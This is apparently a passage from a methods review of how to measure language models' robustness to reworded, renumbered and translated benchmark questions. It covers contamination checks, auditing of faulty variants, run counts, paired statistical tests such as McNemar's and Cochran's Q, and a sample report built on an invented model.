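Comparisons between generations are most reliable within one study, where every model gets the same questions and scoring. MGSM-Pro, the multilingual benchmark with new names and digits, allows two such comparisons. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmark's nine languages, in percent, and drops in percentage points.

| Model | Originals | New digits | Drop | New names and digits plus an irrelevant sentence | Drop |
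| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.4 | 71.4 | 12.0 | 68.3 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 72.7 | 12.7 | 70.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.2 | 84.8 | 4.4 | 82.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.9 | 55.6 | 3.3 | 51.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.2 | 74.5 | 5.7 | 69.4 | 10.8 |

From Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, accuracy on the originals rose by 2 points, but stability did not improve. From 2.5 to 3.0, accuracy rose by 3.8 points and the accuracy drop with new digits shrank by about two-thirds. Part of that improvement may come from different settings, because Xu and colleagues could switch off thinking mode in the 2.5 model but only minimize it in the 3.0 model. Even a little written calculation would help with arithmetic, which was the 2.5 model's main weakness in English.

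Xu and colleagues also describe Qwen 3.5 as more robust than Qwen 3, yet its drops in the table are larger. Which model is more robust depends on the language. Averaged over all six kinds of variation, the share of correct answers lost fell from about 15% with Qwen 3 to 9% with Qwen 3.5 in the five low-resource languages, but rose from about 3.5% to 6.6% in the four high-resource ones. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 35% to 71% in the low-resource languages. In the high-resource languages, Qwen 3.5 was about 2 points ahead of Qwen 3 on the original questions but slightly behind it once the questions changed.

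Model size is a poor guide to stability. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B have the same number of parameters, but Gemma lost 12.4 points of accuracy when the digits changed and Qwen lost 5.7. Within the gpt-oss family, the larger model was more stable. The 120B version lost 8.7 points on problems with new names, new digits and an irrelevant sentence, while the 20B version lost 14.7. All three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) lost about 17 points on the same test. Xu and colleagues report that Gemma's drop worsens with size, but their figures don't support this. The loss as a share of starting accuracy shrinks from 34% for the smallest model to 24% for the largest.

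### Newly written questions

Researchers could check for memorization without writing new questions if they could detect it from the model itself. Li and colleagues tested this by training base models on 200 problems, up to 20 times over, and then trying to tell those problems from unseen ones by the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.51 and 0.65. If such a test finds no memorization, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model has not trained on a benchmark.

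Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. To ensure the new problems were no harder than the old ones, the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match with people. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.

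Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and it fell for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests memorization. But even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still got more than half of them right.

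The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Later results suggest that accuracy now drops mainly on new versions of harder benchmarks. *VeRA* (2026) compares 16 models on published problems and newly generated versions of them. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 0.35 points higher on the new versions. On AIME 2025, it fell from 79.2% to 72.1%, and all 16 models did worse. The drop was about twice as large on AIME 2024, which had been public for a year longer.

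Fresh versions of competition problems could be harder than the originals, whose numbers are chosen to work out neatly. As a control, *VeRA* applies the same procedure to Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set of similarly difficult problems. The drop on AIME 2024 was 13.2 points larger than on this control, which is hard to explain unless the models were familiar with the published exam. The AIME 2025 result is less certain, because 7 points is only about two of the 30 original problems, and all 16 models were tested on the same problems.

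A model can also score lower on new questions because it fails to finish its reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones. Every answer it finished on the 2025 exam was correct, so the whole loss came from unfinished reasoning.

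The paper attributes this to the newer problems being harder, not to the model relying on memory. But memory could also help a model finish, because remembering the solution can guide its reasoning. Comparing how often the model finishes old problems and fresh versions of them would help separate the two explanations.

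## How to check the variants and report the result

A faulty variant lowers accuracy just as a failure of reasoning would, so a researcher should check the variants before interpreting any drop. The researcher must then decide how many variants and runs to use, which statistical test fits, and what to publish.

### Checking the variants

Thomas and Thomas propose a first check that takes little work, a cross-model audit. Several models answer every original and every variant, and the audit flags a variant if most of the models fail it after getting the original right. With nine models the threshold is six failures, and with four models it is three. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so when most of them fail the same rewording, the fault is often in the rewording.

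They ran the audit with four models on MathCheck, a published benchmark whose paraphrases were written by GPT-4 Turbo. The audit flagged 4 paraphrases in 129 groups of questions and cost less than $10. The table shows how many groups each model solved in both the original and the paraphrased form.

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the 4 flagged groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
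| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

Removing the four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because it had solved three of them and the other models had solved none. The drop in rank reflects a small difference in results, since only one group separates each of the last three places from the next.

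A flagged variant may also be sound. In one of the four, the paraphrase changes 0.5 hours a day to 30 minutes. All four models answered 2,100 instead of 35, and 2,100 minutes is 35 hours. If the paraphrase still asked for hours, the question was sound and the models answered in the wrong unit. In another, three models gave the length of a throw (1,200 feet) instead of how far it went beyond a certain range (200 feet). If the paraphrase still asked for the second distance, GPT-4o read the question correctly, and that was part of the reason it lost its rank.

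The audit's main weakness is that models may share a real failure. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that errors are correlated across models. For example, an audit that followed the majority of models would discard most of Golsefid's impossible-premise questions, because the three commercial models rarely identified them as unanswerable.

The audit also misses faults that don't change the models' answers. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand and found four other bad paraphrases. In one of the original problems, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight, which comes to 498 pounds. The paraphrase is worded "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace", which comes to 998 on the usual reading. The models still gave 498. Such faults have little effect on the average score, but they penalize a model that takes the wording literally.

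Some kinds of rewording go wrong far more often than others. In Thomas and Thomas's data, 7 of 15 audited paraphrases that changed a logical connective were wrong. For example, GPT-4o reworded the theorem that a number which divides two others also divides their sum. In its version, a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Removing the seven wrong paraphrases cut the failure rate for this kind of rewording from 22% to about 11%, so they accounted for about half of the apparent brittleness.

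Another approach is to filter the variants before testing any model on them. Golsefid's software generated 5,673 candidates and rejected 1,200, or 21%. It checked that each candidate kept the original quantities, and language models judged whether it kept the meaning. Some of the rejected candidates may not have been faulty, because added background text also had to lengthen the problem by a set amount. Golsefid did not have people check the language models' judgments, but recommends doing so.

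Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with typos or with deleted, merged or split words, and it found only five (0.2%) that had lost essential information. They also compared its judgments with those of human annotators, and the two agreed on 94% of the pairs. If GPT-5 passed nearly every pair in that sample too, the annotators must have rejected about 6%, so the true share of damaged questions could be well above 0.2%.

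A sensible procedure is to have software confirm that numbers and formulas are unchanged, then have people read every variant that the cross-model audit flags and a random sample of the rest, without seeing which models failed. The sample should be large, because even if 100 random variants contain no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is as big as many of the accuracy drops reported in this literature. If the readers disagree about a variant, the researcher can report the result with and without it.

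The record should also include the exact software and settings, because two studies of "typos" may have little in common, as with the test that misspelled a tenth of the words and the one that misspelled half. *perturber* (2026) points out that researchers keep rewriting the same perturbations with small differences, which makes results hard to compare, and it offers 68 standard ones in 11 families.

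### How many variants and runs

Xu and colleagues compared three, five and ten instances of each MGSM-Pro question, where an instance is a template filled with one set of names and numbers. Averaged over 18 models, the reported 95% margin was ±3.5 points with three instances, ±1.8 with five and ±1.1 with ten. They recommend using five instances per question.

Averaging five scores instead of three should narrow the margin of error by about a fifth, but the actual gain is larger. The rest probably comes from a more reliable estimate of the spread between scores. A standard t-interval accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate by multiplying the standard error by 4.3 with three scores but only 2.8 with five.

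Their evidence about rankings is weaker. Four of the top ten models changed rank when the number of instances rose from three to five, but two of those changes look like a copying error. GPT-5's average goes from 70.4% to 73.3% and DeepSeek V3's from 73.3% to 70.5%, while no other model's moves by more than 0.5 points. The other two models that changed rank, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, were within 0.3 points of each other both times. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell from third place on the original questions to seventh on five instances, but that comparison changes the questions as well as their number.

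Five instances per question are a reasonable default, but they don't replace a larger set of questions. The margins above cover only the variation from the choice of names and numbers. For a model with 84% accuracy, the choice of 248 questions can add a standard error of up to 2.3 points, however many instances each question has. Measuring the consistency rate takes even more questions. For a rate of 75%, Thomas and Thomas give a margin of ±12 points with 50 questions, ±8 with 100 and ±6 with 200.

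A drop in accuracy on a very small test set may be due to chance. In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model paraphrase all 30 problems from AIME 2026 and another check the results. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a net loss of one problem, and the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a net loss of three. They take this as confirmation that models are sensitive to paraphrase. But even if the smaller model lost exactly three problems and gained none, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

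The same caution applies to their positive result. MAGENTA translates a model's answer into a formal statement, tries to prove it with a proof checker, and sends failed attempts back for correction. With it, both models solved all 30 problems in both forms. A score of 30 out of 30 has a 95% interval of about 89% to 100%, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The system also gets several attempts, so it can recover from a paraphrase that misled the model at first. Leang and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient evidence against contamination, and say new numbers would be a stronger test.

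If 10% of answers change between right and wrong from the original to the variant, and twice as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 3.3 points. A test needs roughly 700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Each version also needs at least two runs, to separate the effect of the wording from run-to-run variation.

### Testing paired answers

McNemar's test, which Karim and colleagues used on their six-country variants, also works for paraphrases. Suppose an invented model answers 500 questions and a paraphrase of each:

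| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 420 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 14 | 36 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 86.8%. The test excludes the 456 questions with the same result in both forms and calculates how often 44 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14, which is about 2% of the time (p = 0.024 with the formula given for the six-country study).

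Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would give p = 0.11, and the drop would look like noise. When few answers change, an exact calculation is safer than the formula. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, gives the exact calculation. It treats the number of changes in one direction as following a binomial distribution with probability 0.5.

The test detects a net drop in accuracy but doesn't measure instability, because answers that change from right to wrong are offset by those that change from wrong to right. It also assumes that the pairs are independent, but five instances of the same question are related. The mixed models described for GSM-Symbolic can account for this grouping.

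The same test can compare two models on one set of questions. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of 268 research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.243), so the results don't show which model is better. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as correct if at least two answers were. This is a simple way to combine runs, but it scores a question solved twice the same as one solved all three times.

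With more than two versions, Cochran's Q tests whether accuracy is the same in all of them. Let $C_j$ be the number of questions right in version $j$, $\bar{C}$ the average of these numbers, and $R_i$ the number of versions in which question $i$ is right. With $k$ versions,

$$Q = \frac{k(k-1)\sum_j (C_j - \bar{C})^2}{\sum_i R_i(k - R_i)}.$$

The numerator grows as the versions' scores diverge. Only questions with mixed results add to the denominator, because $R_i(k-R_i)$ is zero when the model gets every version of a question right or every version wrong.

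For example, a model gets 86 of 100 original questions right, 83 of the paraphrases and 77 of the versions with typos. The average is 82, so the numerator is 6 × (16 + 1 + 25) = 252. If 16 questions are right in exactly two versions and 4 in only one, the denominator is 40 and Q is 6.3. This is above 5.99, the 5% threshold for three versions, so accuracy differs between at least two of them.

Pairwise tests can then help identify which versions differ, but running several of them requires a stricter threshold. Suppose a model answers 12 questions correctly in the original and incorrectly with typos, and 3 the other way round. The exact p-value is 0.035, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. The researcher can then say that the versions differ, but can't say confidently which ones.

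Thomas and Thomas propose running Cochran's Q on each theorem separately to find the ones on which a model is inconsistent. This can't work with one answer per version, because each theorem then gives only one row of results. Q equals $k-1$ whenever that row contains both right and wrong answers, no matter how many versions the model failed. The test would need repeated runs of every version.

Comparing many models raises the same multiple-testing problem. Six models make 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference more than half the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and argues that a ranking needs both paired questions and a correction for the number of comparisons.

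### One score or several

Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each case is one perturbation on one benchmark, run once, and any swap between two models counts as a change, so some of the changes are probably due to chance. Rankings based on averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks are more stable. In the tests without worked examples, the order changed under 6 of the 15 perturbations, and each time only two neighboring models swapped places. Typos lowered every model's average by at least 7 points but didn't change the order, while all three kinds of paraphrase put Llama 3.1 70B ahead of Llama 3.3 70B.

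In Thomas and Thomas's tests, no model was best on every kind of rewording, and they conclude that the choice of rewordings determines the ranking. That seems right in principle, but their main example, the opposite weaknesses of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, is weak evidence. The two models differ by four statements out of 24 on reversed comparisons and by two out of 50 on unpacked definitions. With groups this small, even a model that was truly best on every kind of rewording would probably score lower than another model on at least one.

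There is a case for reporting a single combined score, since someone choosing a model has to make one decision and an average over many variants is less noisy than the individual scores. If nobody publishes a combined score, readers will make up their own, perhaps from the first row they notice.

The weight given to each group of perturbations can decide which model looks more stable. Romanou and colleagues average the worst drop from each of four groups, which gives 5.1 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 6.6 for Qwen3 8B, so GPT-5 looks more stable. Qwen's largest drop, 16.5 points, comes from characters added around the prompt. Without that group, GPT-5's average drop is 6.6 points and Qwen's is 3.4. The second comparison is more relevant to someone whose users never put stray characters, such as quotation marks, around their prompts.

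The best compromise is to report each kind of perturbation first, and to add a combined score only for a stated use, with weights chosen before the results are known. A customer-service company, for example, could weight typos by how often its customers make them. The combined score should exclude unanswerable questions, which distorted Golsefid's overall curve, as well as harder problems.

### A filled-in report

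The tables below report on the invented model from the McNemar example. The first describes the test as a whole.

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning setting | High; default temperature; limit of 64,000 tokens, including the reasoning trace |
| Questions and variants | 500 questions, with one variant of each kind |
| Variant checks | People read 38 flagged variants and 300 random ones, and replaced 21 |
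| Runs | Four of each original, two of each variant; scores use the first run |
| Accuracy on originals | 90.0% (95% interval 87.1% to 92.3%) |
| Consistency rate, three English answer-preserving variants | 76.8% |
| CIR, same three variants | 16.0% |
| CIR with three reruns in place of the variants | 6.9% |

The second gives the results by kind. "Changed" means the result went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Refusals and cut-off answers are counts out of 500, and both are scored as wrong.

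| Version | Accuracy | Drop in points (95% interval) | Changed from original | Changed on rerun | Refused | Cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.0% | | | 6.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 86.8% | 3.2 (0.6 to 5.8) | 8.8% | 6.4% | 0 | 3 |
| Typos, numbers intact | 85.0% | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.0) | 12.2% | 7.6% | 1 | 11 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.4% | 0.6 (−1.5 to 2.7) | 5.8% | 6.2% | 0 | 2 |
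| New numbers | 88.2% | 1.8 (−0.8 to 4.4) | 9.0% | 6.4% | 0 | 4 |
| Swahili translation | 81.0% | 9.0 (5.6 to 12.4) | 15.8% | 8.4% | 3 | 14 |

Adding irrelevant sentences changed no more results than rerunning did. The drops for typos and Swahili are still significant after correcting for five tests, but the drop for paraphrases is not. The CIR is 16.0%, but reruns alone produce 6.9%, so chance would account for less than half of it, and the rest suggests an effect of wording.

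The version with typos has 25 more wrong answers than the originals, and answers cut off at the token limit account for 9 of those 25. A higher limit might therefore shrink the drop in accuracy to 3.2 points. Leaving out the cut-off answers would hide the problem, though. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an older pipeline that dropped a question whenever the software couldn't read the answer to one or both versions. If a perturbation makes a model ramble until it runs out of tokens, that rule removes failures that the perturbation caused.

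The accuracy interval uses Wilson's method, which still works when accuracy is near 100% and the usual formula can give a margin of zero. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses both this method and McNemar's test, and publishes the raw result of every pair for all 19 models. Anyone can then recompute the tables without running a model, remove a variant that turns out to be faulty, or apply different weights.
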